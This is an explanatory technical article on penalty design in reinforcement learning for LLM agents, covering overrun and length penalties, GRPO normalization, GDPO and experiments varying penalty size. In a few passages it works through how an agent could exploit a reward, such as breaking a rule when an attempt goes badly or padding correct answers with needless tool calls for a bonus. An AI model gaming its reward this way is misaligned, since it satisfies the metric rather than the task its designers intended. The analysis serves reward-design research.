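The penalties in DAPO and for Golubev and colleagues' coding agent both reach −1 at the limit, but the task rewards have different scales. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the full penalty removes half the gap between them. A correct answer at the limit scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Golubev and colleagues give 1 for a passing patch and 0 for a failing one, so the same penalty removes the whole gap. A passing patch submitted on turn 40 of the first stage scores 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted within ten turns.

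A cap prevents this. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to plan the synthesis of a target molecule. The agent works backwards from the target, one reaction at a time, until every ingredient is a chemical it can buy. It pays two charges of the same form:

$$\delta(x) = \min\bigl(0.3,\; 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, x - 20)\bigr)$$

In one penalty, *x* is the number of times the agent has asked a second model to propose reactions, and in the other it is the route's depth in reaction steps. Neither penalty counts turns directly. A completed route receives a reward of 1 minus both penalties, with small further deductions for faulty tool calls. An incomplete route receives −1, and a rollout with no valid tool calls receives −1.5.

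With 30 calls the agent loses 0.2, and with 35 it loses the maximum of 0.3. Without the cap, the penalty would cancel the entire reward of 1 at 70 calls. The environment also blocks routes deeper than 30 steps, so the depth penalty can't exceed 0.2. A completed route therefore scores at least 0.5 before deductions for faulty calls, well above the −1 for failure. However, after 35 calls the agent has no further reason to limit its calls.

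The penalties seem to have had a modest effect. On 190 test molecules, the agent trained with both penalties solved 53.3% in a single attempt, compared with 51.2% without the depth penalty and 50.8% without the penalty on calls. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated test runs. The depth penalty did appear to make routes shorter. The agent beat the reference route on about 38 molecules with it and 31 without it. Doubling the rate and the cap of both penalties lowered the success rate to 48.3%.

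Despite the penalties, the average rollout grew from about 12 turns to 27 during training, as the agent learned to keep searching productively instead of failing early.

A flat penalty stays the same size however far the agent goes over the limit. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used flat penalties to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor that talks a simulated student through a mathematics problem. The dialogue ends when the tutor writes a closing marker, or after 16 turns counting both speakers. The student model then attempts the problem eight times, and the tutor's task reward is the share of correct attempts. Judge models also check the teaching, and the tutor loses points if any of them rejects it, for instance because the tutor gave the answer away.

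Two of the smaller reward terms concern length. The tutor gets a bonus of 0.1 for ending the dialogue before the sixteenth turn, and loses 0.5 if any of its messages hits a token cap. A tutor that reaches the turn limit loses only the bonus. Each of the student's eight attempts is worth 0.125 if correct, so ending early raises the total reward only if the student loses no correct attempts as a result. The penalty for an overlong message equals the value of four correct attempts. The reward therefore limits message length much more strictly than conversation length, which seems right for teaching, since the student may need another question.

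There is little direct evidence on whether graded penalties train better than flat ones. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims using image tools, compared the two for invalid tool use, with the same model, data and training settings. One run used a coarse penalty, while the other distinguished between malformed calls, failed calls, repeated errors and stopping after an error. The graded penalty gave smoother curves for reward, loss and update size. However, these penalties were for errors rather than for exceeding a limit, and smoother training does not necessarily produce a better agent. For limits, the main argument for a graded penalty is still that it puts some pressure on the agent before the cut-off.

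### Which rollouts pay

If the penalty applies to every rollout, failures of different lengths get different scores. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard bug fail, four after 10 turns and four after 40. Under the penalty that Golubev and colleagues used in their first stage, the short failures score 0 and the long ones score −1. Training then makes the short failures more likely, whether the agent spent the long attempts looping or debugging carefully.

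If the penalty applies only to successful attempts, eight failed attempts at a task all get the same score, and the group has no effect on the model. The RetroAgent reward works this way. An unsolved molecule scores −1 whether the agent made 10 calls or 80, as long as at least one call was valid, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early on a hard molecule.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, lists the scope of the penalty as a setting. For its largest model, the team trained a separate expert in each of five areas and penalized three of the experts for malformed tool calls, calls to nonexistent tools, and repeated calls. Penalties for overruns require the same choice of scope. The last column of the table shows the share of rollouts with at least one malformed call or call to a nonexistent tool, at the beginning and end of training.

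| Expert | Penalty values | Applied to | Rollouts with an invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 0.3 and 0.05 | All rollouts | 32.2% → 0.10% |
| Search | 0.3 and 0.1 | Correct rollouts only | 28.6% → 0.73% |
| Tool use | 0.3 and 0.1 | Correct rollouts only | Almost none throughout |

The search expert eliminated nearly all its invalid calls within 20 training steps, even though failed rollouts received no reward. Its average task reward was already 55% at the start, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. An agent that rarely succeeds would have far fewer. The experts worked on different tasks, so the table can't show which scope is better.

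Penalties can also make progress look larger than it is. The knowledge-work expert's reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its task reward alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties. Plotting the two curves separately, as the K2 team did, makes this easy to see.

The K2 team masked rollouts that overran the limit but kept them in the group mean, as Zeng and colleagues did for video questions. During training, the share of search rollouts cut off by the limit rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. We would expect this rise if masking removes the direct pressure to finish in time, but the rollouts were also collecting more retrieved text, and there was no unmasked run for comparison.

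Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, chose the scope separately for each kind of behavior. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions about images and text with up to 75 tool turns. There is no charge for the number of turns. Instead, the agent loses 0.1 for each of four behaviors:

- stopping after fewer than three tool calls
- using up the token allowance for a turn without calling a tool or giving a correct answer
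- repeating stock phrases that suggest its reasoning has stalled
- repeating a search, or making one that closely resembles an earlier search

The first three penalties apply only to unsuccessful rollouts, because an agent that can answer correctly after one search should be free to stop there. Repeated searches incur a 0.1 penalty even when the answer is correct, since they waste a call either way. A fully correct answer also earns a bonus of 0.1 if the harness never had to force the agent to use a tool.

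If *a* is the judge's score for the answer, from 0 to 1, *b* is the bonus and *p* is the sum of the penalties, the reward is

$$r = z \cdot \max(0,\; a + b - p)$$

The factor *z* is 0 if the agent ever made several tool calls in one turn, which the rules forbid, and 1 otherwise. The floor at zero exists because of this rule. Without the floor, a rollout with a wrong answer and two penalties would score −0.2, while one that broke the rule would score 0. The agent would then have a reason to break the rule whenever an attempt was going badly.

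However, the floor also cancels the penalties for completely wrong answers: if *a* is 0, the reward is 0 whether the agent stalled, looped or worked sensibly. The three penalties that apply only to unsuccessful rollouts therefore matter only when the answer earns partial credit. For example, two penalties reduce the reward for a half-right answer from 0.5 to 0.3. Setting the score for breaking the rule to −0.5 would have kept it the lowest possible reward without this side effect, since the four penalties add up to at most 0.4.

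A designer can also penalize only part of a rollout. *TreeFlex* (2026), which trains search and coding agents, applies its penalties only to successful rollouts and, for a failed action, only to that action's tokens. The Laguna reward similarly applies −0.05 to the tokens of a step that caused a tool error. Targeting specific tokens avoids discouraging the good turns in the same rollout. Length is harder to penalize this way because an overrun, unlike an error, usually results from many turns that each looked reasonable.

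### Subtracting or multiplying

Song and colleagues apply the penalty by multiplication, giving unsubmitted patches half credit. When the task reward is either 1 or 0, multiplying it by 0.5 has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from successes only, because a failure scores 0 either way.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward and multiplying the reward by a factor have different effects when answers can earn partial credit. Suppose an answer earns 0.4 before the penalty. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for a completely wrong answer that incurred no penalty. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.2, which is still better than 0, as it would be with any positive multiplier.

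Multiplying the score by a fraction doesn't work, however, when failures have negative scores. In DAPO, a wrong answer scores −1. Halving that for excessive length would raise it to −0.5, so the model would score higher by making its wrong answers longer. Rewards like DAPO's or RetroAgent's need a subtracted penalty, or a multiplier that applies only to successes.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) uses multiplication for a bonus, to encourage a search agent to search more. A judge grades the answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the agent receives

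$$R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y, \qquad R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15)\cdot R_{\text{acc}}$$

where *N* is the number of tool calls. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. At that point it is worth 0.135 for a fully correct answer, about 0.034 for a quarter-correct one and nothing for a wrong one. A bonus that didn't depend on the answer would pay the agent simply for making calls. Here it can still gain by adding needless calls to a correct answer, but only up to the cap.

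Whether the penalty is multiplied or subtracted also matters when every rollout in a group fails, which happened in about half of the groups in Tang and colleagues' plain run. If failures score 0, a multiplied penalty keeps every score at 0, so the group has no effect on the model, while a subtracted penalty makes the shorter failures more likely.

Under the original GRPO formula, even a large penalty on successes can have no effect. If the rewards for all three successes in a group drop from 1 to 0.7 and the failures stay at 0, the standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion, so dividing by it leaves the advantages unchanged. With this division, the penalty has an effect only when it lowers the rewards of some successes more than others. Without the division, the advantages in the example shrink by 30% and the whole group has less influence on training.

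The strictest option is to replace the whole reward with a fixed penalty. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues compared this with subtracting a penalty when training a tutor, though they penalized poor teaching rather than length. In one version, the tutor lost 1 point if a judge rejected the conversation but kept its credit for the student's correct attempts. In the other, a rejected conversation scored −1 regardless of how well the student did. With subtraction, the student's success rate rose by 24.7 percentage points after tutoring, and the tutor gave away the solution in 18.4% of conversations. With replacement, the success rate rose by 12.6 points, and the tutor gave away the solution in 5.3% of conversations.

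The stricter rule increased compliance but made the tutor less helpful to the student. When the tutor could write private reasoning before each message, the gain under replacement was 20.5 points and the tutor gave away 6.9% of solutions, so the trade-off was not fixed. Withholding the whole reward after an overrun could plausibly involve a similar trade-off.

### The forms side by side

In the table, *T* is the number of turns, *L* the number of tokens, and *N* the number of tool calls. Designers chose all these penalty amounts before training, but some other methods adjust the coefficient during training.

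| Source | Form | Formula | Size | What it limits or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dialogue systems | Charge from the first turn | $20s - T$ | Typically 1 per turn, against a bonus of 20 | Turns |
| *DAPO* (single answers) | Graded, close to the limit | $(16{,}384 - L)/4{,}096$ | Up to 1 | Tokens in the answer |
| Golubev and colleagues | Graded, from turn 10 | $(10 - T)/(T_{\max} - 10)$ | Up to 1 | Turns |
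| Zhu, Gan and colleagues | Capped charges on completed routes | $\min(0.3,\ 0.02\max(0, x - 20))$ | Up to 0.3 each | Calls to a reaction model; depth of the route |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Flat penalty and flat bonus | $-0.5$; $+0.1$ | 0.5; 0.1 | Tokens per message; ending before turn 16 |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | Flat penalty for stopping too early | $-0.1$ | 0.1; an overrun scores 0 | Too few tool calls |
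| *K2-Horizon* | Subtracted from all or only correct rollouts | Task reward minus penalty | 0.3 and 0.05, or 0.3 and 0.1 | Malformed, nonexistent and repeated tool calls |
| Tai and colleagues | Flat penalties with a floor at zero | $z\max(0,\ a + b - p)$ | 0.1 per behavior | Idling, stalled turns, repeated phrases and searches |
| *LexiHorizon* | Bonus multiplied by the task reward | $\min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}}$ | Up to 0.135 | Rewards up to 30 tool calls |

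## How does the size of a penalty change what the agent is taught to prefer?

The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the task reward. If solving the task earns 1 point, a penalty of 0.5 makes a late success worth less than a timely one but more than a failure. A penalty of 1.5 makes a late success worth less than failing on time. The size also determines when an agent with a doubtful patch should submit it rather than keep working. But GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of scores in its group, and in some groups this removes the effect of the penalty's size.

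### Ranking the four outcomes

An attempt can succeed or fail, and it can end within the limit or go past it. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the designer subtracts a penalty *p* from every overrun. A late success then scores $1-p$ and a late failure scores $-p$, which gives two possible orders:

$$p < 1:\quad \text{timely success} > \text{late success} > \text{timely failure} > \text{late failure}$$

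$$p > 1:\quad \text{timely success} > \text{timely failure} > \text{late success} > \text{late failure}$$

At exactly $p = 1$, a late success and a timely failure both score 0.

A run that exceeds the limit can succeed only if the harness grades unfinished work or lets the agent continue. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) let most of their agents continue. Two of the rewards they compared give every overrun the same score, 0 in one and −1 in the other, whether or not it solved the task.

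| Outcome | Subtract 0.5 | Subtract 1.5 | Every overrun scores 0 | Every overrun scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late success | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Timely failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late failure | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Scoring every overrun 0 makes running over no worse than failing on time. Lowering that score to −1 teaches the agent to prefer giving up on time to running over, even if the late attempt would have solved the task.

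Whether a late success should score above a timely failure depends on what the limit is for. If the deployed agent will be cut off at the limit, a late success gives the user nothing, so a score of 0 is appropriate. A score of −1 makes sense only if an overrun is worse for the user than a timely failure, for instance because someone is waiting for the result. If the limit exists mainly to save compute during training, a late success still contains a working solution, and a penalty below 1 preserves most of the incentive to find it. Lamb and colleagues also tested penalties adjusted during training, and capped the total penalty at 1 so that a late success would never score below a timely failure.

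The threshold is 1 only because success and failure are 1 point apart. Success and failure are 2 points apart in *DAPO*'s reward for single answers, so Lamb and colleagues halved *DAPO*'s maximum penalty, from 1 to 0.5, when they adapted it to a task reward of 0 or 1.

A designer can also widen the gap between success and failure instead of shrinking the penalty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, did this for models that write single answers to mathematics problems. Their Powered Length Penalty is really a bonus for short correct answers. In the version they analyze, a correct answer of *L* tokens scores

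$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}$$

and a wrong answer scores 0. They compare a reward that ranges from 1 to 1.4 for correct answers with one that ranges from 0.6 to 1. Both favor short answers over long ones by the same amount, but the longest correct answer beats a wrong one by 1 point under the first reward and by only 0.6 under the second. Ling and colleagues credit this wider gap for the fairly stable accuracy of their models as answers became shorter.

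Ranking a late success above a timely failure doesn't guarantee that training will make it more likely. For that, its score must also exceed the group mean. If *k* of the *G* rollouts in a group succeed and exactly one of them is late, while the failures all end on time, the late success has a positive advantage only when

$$p < \frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, the penalty *p* must be below 0.86 to encourage a late success if one other rollout succeeded, below 0.57 if three others did, and below 0.14 if six others did. A single value of *p* therefore encourages late successes on hard tasks and discourages them on easy ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect for length penalties. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, some of the longer correct ones inevitably get negative advantages. Its remedy is a penalty small enough that a typical good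 response, though not necessarily every one, keeps a positive advantage.

### Submitting now or going on

Suppose the agent has a draft patch and few turns left. If it submits now, the patch passes with probability 0.3. If it goes on, it hits the limit with probability 0.3, and otherwise submits a better patch that passes with probability 0.6. If *o* is the score for an overrun, the expected scores are

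$$V_{\text{submit}} = 0.3, \qquad V_{\text{go on}} = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3\,o = 0.42 + 0.3\,o$$

If an overrun scores 0, continuing has an expected score of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for submitting, so the agent should keep working. If an overrun scores −1, the expected score of continuing falls to 0.12, so the agent should submit. The two choices are equal when the overrun score $o$ is −0.4.

Continuing solves the task in time in 42% of cases, compared with 30% for submitting, but it carries a 30% risk of an overrun. Scoring an overrun at −1 teaches the agent to submit, which removes that risk but lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points. This is worthwhile if an overrun does more harm than losing 0.4 of a solved task, so the break-even score is −0.4. A designer who chooses −1 treats each overrun as equal in harm to one lost success.

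The size of the penalty matters most near the limit. With the same success rates, an agent should submit once its risk of hitting the limit exceeds 50% if overruns score 0, or about 19% if they score −1. An agent with plenty of turns left should behave the same way under either score.

The agent's preference is much more sensitive to the size of the penalty on hard tasks. Suppose the current patch is certain to fail. If the agent continues, it has a 0.7 probability of overrunning and, if it doesn't overrun, a 0.1 probability of producing a passing patch. Continuing is then worth $0.03 + 0.7\,o$, where $o$ is the overrun score, so any $o$ below about −0.04 makes it better to submit the failing patch. A penalty that is small compared with the reward of 1 can still be large compared with the agent's chance of earning that reward.

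A subtracted penalty has less effect if late successes keep their task reward. Suppose half the overruns in the original example eventually solve the task. An overrun then scores $0.5 - p$ on average, and the agent should continue unless $p$ exceeds 0.9.

The agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic, because training makes whichever choice scored better on average more likely, provided the agent sometimes tries both. But the agent must know how many turns remain to match its choice to the risk, so Lamb and colleagues tell the agent its remaining budget after every turn. In their experiments, scoring overruns −1 instead of 0 generally improved compliance but reduced average success within budget, possibly because the agent became more hesitant near the limit.

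This calculation still holds when the group mean is subtracted from the scores. Lamb and colleagues show that, before clipping and filtering, the subtraction keeps the direction of the expected update and only multiplies its size by $1 - 1/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation does not preserve that update, which is one reason they left it out.

### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the size

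Suppose all four rollouts in a group solve the task and one of them loses either 0.05 or 0.5 for running long.

| Scores | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.95 | +0.58 (three rollouts), −1.73 | +0.0125 (three rollouts), −0.0375 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | +0.58 (three rollouts), −1.73 | +0.125 (three rollouts), −0.375 |

Without division by the standard deviation, a penalty ten times larger has ten times the effect. With the division, both penalties have the same effect, because the standard deviation also becomes ten times larger. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two rollouts, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores.

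The size of the penalty still matters in groups that contain both successes and failures, because the task reward accounts for most of the spread. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, two succeed on time, two succeed late and four fail on time. After rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, a penalty of 0.05 separates the on-time successes from the late ones by 0.10, and a penalty of 0.5 separates them by 1.21. If all eight succeed, four on time and four late, the separation is 2 for either penalty, so the 0.05 penalty has nearly twenty times as much effect as in the mixed group.

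Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, derived this result for single answers to mathematics problems. Their reward subtracts up to $\alpha$ from a correct answer depending on its length, and they keep $\alpha$ below 1 so that even a very long correct answer beats a wrong one. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the scores are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer has an advantage of

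$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

for any $\alpha$ above zero. When they trained with the division, the answers quickly became shorter and accuracy dropped sharply. For their main experiments, they compared each score with the average of the other scores in its group and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

Ling and colleagues had the same problem when they tried their Powered Length Penalty with GRPO. The answers shrank rapidly, and they concluded that the model was optimizing only length, not accuracy. They give no figures for these runs, but their explanation fits GRPO's formula. When all answers are correct, the length bonuses differ only slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences.

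Dividing by the standard deviation also defeats the purpose of their formula, which is to reduce the pressure to shorten the long answers that hard problems require. With $\alpha = 4$, a correct answer of 300 tokens scores 0.068 more than one of 600 tokens, but one of 7,000 tokens scores only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. In a group with only correct answers, the division makes both differences equally important.

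Ling and colleagues switched to Arora and Zanette's undivided comparison. They trained on 3,200 grade-school mathematics questions, with eight answers to each. On similar test questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 1,629 tokens to 218, while its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, which is much harder, its answers shrank by 29% and its accuracy rose slightly, from 54.7% to 55.7%. Answers could therefore become much shorter without a collapse in accuracy, but these results don't isolate the effect of removing the division.

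Another experiment suggests that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always produce the shortest answers. *ExpThink* (2026), which also studies single answers, divides by the number of correct answers in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation instead left accuracy similar but made answers 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. The experiment compared two divisors, not training with and without division, so it doesn't contradict the calculation above, but it shows that the choice of divisor can change answer length in either direction.

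According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), magnifying small differences helps if they are reliable and hurts if they are mostly noise. Its experiments concern scores from a model that judges writing, but turn counts can be noisy too. Two equally good attempts to fix a bug may take 31 and 33 turns because one search happened to return a more useful line. If every attempt in the group succeeds, a per-turn penalty combined with dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns that accident into a strong preference for the shorter attempt.

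The division is especially risky when *p* is close to 1. Suppose four rollouts succeed late and four fail on time. Raising the penalty from 0.95 to 1.05 changes the late successes' score from 0.05 to −0.05, and their advantage after division from +1 to −1. Without the division, their advantage would change only from +0.025 to −0.025, so the increase would hardly matter.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

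When every rollout in a group fails, an overrun penalty is the only training signal, so the agent learns only to fail without exceeding the limit.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of this kind, in which a model could solve a problem by running code. Four of the eight rollouts reached the 8,192-token cap without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after one failed attempt to run it. The other three used all 8 turns and settled on a flawed program. The model learned nothing from this group with only the task reward.

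Suppose the designer had subtracted 0.5 from the five rollouts that were cut off. The mean would be −0.3125, so the three flawed programs would have an advantage of +0.3125 and the other five rollouts −0.1875. This might do some good, because running code is probably better than writing until the text is cut off, but it would also make the flawed program more likely. If the designer had penalized using all 8 turns by the same amount, every rollout would score −0.5 and there would be no training signal.

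Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages +1.29 and −0.77, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.005. Three correct programs and five wrong ones would get the same advantages from the task reward alone, so the model would learn to repeat the flawed program as strongly as if it had been correct.

Lamb and colleagues point out that under a tight budget, every rollout may run over early in training, in which case a fixed penalty has no effect. A penalty that grows with the overrun would still favor smaller overruns, unless every rollout had already reached the maximum penalty.

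These groups are common in some kinds of agent training. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats them as the central difficulty in training agents on hard tasks. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, reports that groups with identical or nearly identical scores tend to become more common as training continues. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a success, and one success is enough for the task reward to affect the comparison. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, the probability that every rollout fails is 17% in a group of eight and 2.8% in a group of sixteen.

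Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that penalizing the length of wrong answers can cause training to collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics problems in a single turn, sampling answers in groups of 16. In one run, they subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward for each answer based on its length, whether the answer was right or wrong. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 test had fallen from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561. A run without a length penalty still had 88.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps.

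Lee and colleagues' explanation for groups with only wrong answers is partly right. For two wrong answers of different lengths, the advantages after division are +1 and −1 regardless of the size of the penalty. But no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are mistaken that the advantages grow without bound as the lengths become more alike. Division is a problem because it can give a difference of a few tokens as much influence as a difference of thousands.

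It is also unclear how much the groups with no correct answer contributed to the collapse. They were probably uncommon, because the model solved most of its test problems from the start. The penalty also applied to correct answers, and one of two runs still collapsed when Lee and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

The most direct remedy is to discard these groups. *DAPO* drops every group in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It checks correctness rather than total reward, so it also removes groups where only the length penalty differs. Adding this filter as the last change raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, though that gain doesn't show how much harm the length penalty had been doing. The filter takes a lot of compute for agents. If just over half of the groups fail completely, as in Tang and colleagues'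 plain run, filling a batch requires at least twice as many rollouts.

### Normalizing each reward term separately

Some methods calculate an advantage for each part of the reward before combining them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed one at NVIDIA because standard GRPO can treat very different results alike. Suppose a rollout can earn one point for correctness and another for format. In a group of two, beating the other rollout on both counts gives the same advantage as beating it on only one. GDPO normalizes each term within the group and adds the results. For a task reward $R_i$ and a penalty term $P_i$, which is 0 for a timely rollout and $-p$ for an overrun, this gives

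$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)} + w\,\frac{P_i - \operatorname{mean}(P)}{\operatorname{std}(P)}$$

where *w* is a weight chosen by the designer. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps their order.

The size of the penalty, *p*, now cancels in every group, not just in those where all rollouts succeed or all fail, so setting it to 0.05 or 0.5 has the same effect. The designer instead controls the penalty's strength through *w*, which is outside the division and therefore keeps its effect even when every rollout succeeds. This solves the problem that Ling and colleagues had with GRPO.

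However, it can change the ranking of the four outcomes. In a group of eight with three timely successes, one late success and four timely failures, and with *w* set to 1, the late success gets +1 for solving the task and −2.65 for running over, a total of −1.65. Each timely failure gets −1 for failing and +0.38 for finishing on time, a total of −0.62. Training therefore discourages the late success more than the failures. To rank the late success above the failures in this group, *w* must be below 0.66, and that threshold changes with the number of successes and overruns. With a simple subtracted penalty, any *p* below 1 would rank late successes above timely failures in every group.

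Separate normalization also magnifies small differences in turns or tokens, because it divides the penalty term by its own standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on a small constant in the divisor to handle terms that barely vary within a group. The constant prevents division by zero when all the penalties are equal, but when they differ, it has little effect unless it is large compared with their standard deviation.

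In Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments, GDPO generally did better than GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write single answers to mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the GDPO model was right 53.1% of the time and exceeded the length limit in 0.2% of answers, compared with 50.2% and 2.1% for the GRPO model. The original model was more accurate than either, at 55.4%, but exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

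Simply removing the division worked badly in another of their experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. After training with standard GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, although the model's accuracy was only slightly lower. The format score may have been too small to have much influence without the magnification that division provides. The same magnification is harmful when a designer wants a small penalty to remain small.

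GDPO does not solve the problem of groups in which every rollout fails, because the task term is then zero and the penalty term still favors the failures that stayed within the limit. In the mathematics experiments, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit.

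Liu, Dong and colleagues had more success when they awarded the length point only for correct answers, so that groups with no correct answers had no effect on the model. This raised the GDPO model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

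## What happened when researchers varied the size?

Most experiments that vary only the size of the penalty use models that write a single long answer to a mathematics problem. The few experiments on agents mostly compare one penalty with none. In both settings, a moderate penalty often shortened attempts with little or no loss of accuracy, and in experiments that tested a wider range of sizes, a large penalty did harm. The same coefficient can be mild under one reward formula and severe under another, so no single threshold for harm applies to all of them.

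### Credit for a correct but overlong answer

*ExpThink* varies the reward for correct answers that are too long. During training, the method records the shortest correct answer the model has given so far to each problem. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record and $r_{\text{pen}}$ if it is longer than that. A wrong answer receives 0. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four values of $r_{\text{pen}}$. The table shows accuracy on three mathematics tests, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

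| Credit for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% (12,019) | 62.0% (8,274) | 81.0% (4,636) |
| 0 | 7.9% (1,510) | 34.5% (736) | 43.6% (314) |
| 0.3 | 16.9% (2,781) | 55.7% (1,511) | 70.4% (651) |
| 0.5 | 28.8% (5,350) | 65.8% (2,921) | 82.2% (1,417) |
| 0.7 | 35.8% (7,557) | 67.9% (4,517) | 84.8% (2,343) |

If long correct answers receive a credit of 0, they score the same as wrong answers, so training discourages both equally. Suppose a group of eight contains one short correct answer, three long correct answers and four wrong ones. With a credit of 0, the mean score is 0.125, and the long correct answers and the wrong ones are all 0.125 below it. With a credit of 0.5, the mean is 0.3125, so the long correct answers are 0.1875 above it and the wrong ones are 0.3125 below.

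Giving overlong answers zero credit is harsher with a shrinking threshold than with a fixed limit. One lucky short solution permanently lowers the threshold, and the model's ordinary correct solutions then count as too long. In a preliminary run without this reward, the average record for the shortest correct solution fell to about 1,000 tokens within 55 training steps, while the average answer was still about 6,300 tokens long. Zero credit would have made many correct answers in such a run count as failures.

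A credit of 0.7 gave accuracy 2 to 7 percentage points higher than a credit of 0.5 on four of the five tests, but answers were over 50% longer. On the fifth, Minerva, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The team ran that test only once, so the drop may be due to chance.

The team prefers a credit of 0.5, partly because it gives more accuracy per thousand tokens than 0.7. That ratio is 23.3 at 0.5, but it is highest, at 61.4, when the credit is 0 and the model gets most of MATH-500 wrong. Choosing the penalty by this ratio alone would therefore select the least accurate model.

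The danger of giving no credit carries over to agents because it follows from the reward formula, but the best value probably differs. *ExpThink* lists interactive tool use as untested, and the fewest turns so far would be a noisy target, because an agent that happened to open the right file first could set a record that careful debugging would rarely match.

### Scaling the reward by relative length

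*Group Relative Reward Rescaling* (GR³), the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compares each answer with the average length in its group. It multiplies the task reward $R_i$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the group average. With $\alpha = 1$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5, and one twice as long earns 0.33. With $\alpha = 0.33$, they earn 0.75 and 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The GR³ team tried five values on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

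| $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% (16,531) | 23.6% (15,799) | 83.9% (5,399) |
| No penalty | 39.6% (13,054) | 31.4% (12,985) | 85.6% (7,138) |
| 0.1 | 43.2% (10,759) | 31.7% (10,701) | 88.2% (3,419) |
| 0.2 | 45.1% (10,174) | 32.4% (10,250) | 88.9% (2,838) |
| 0.33 | 45.2% (8,381) | 32.8% (8,137) | 89.3% (2,214) |
| 0.5 | 40.5% (7,923) | 29.6% (7,399) | 87.1% (1,705) |
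| 1.0 | 34.9% (6,316) | 27.4% (5,927) | 83.0% (848) |

Every penalty value up to 0.33 led to higher accuracy and shorter answers on these tests than training without a penalty. The team suggests that long, repetitive answers spread the reward over many tokens that contribute little. At 1.0, the model gained only about half as much on AIME 2024 as it did without a penalty, and its MATH-500 score fell slightly below the original model's. The differences between 0.1 and 0.33 are small enough to be training noise.

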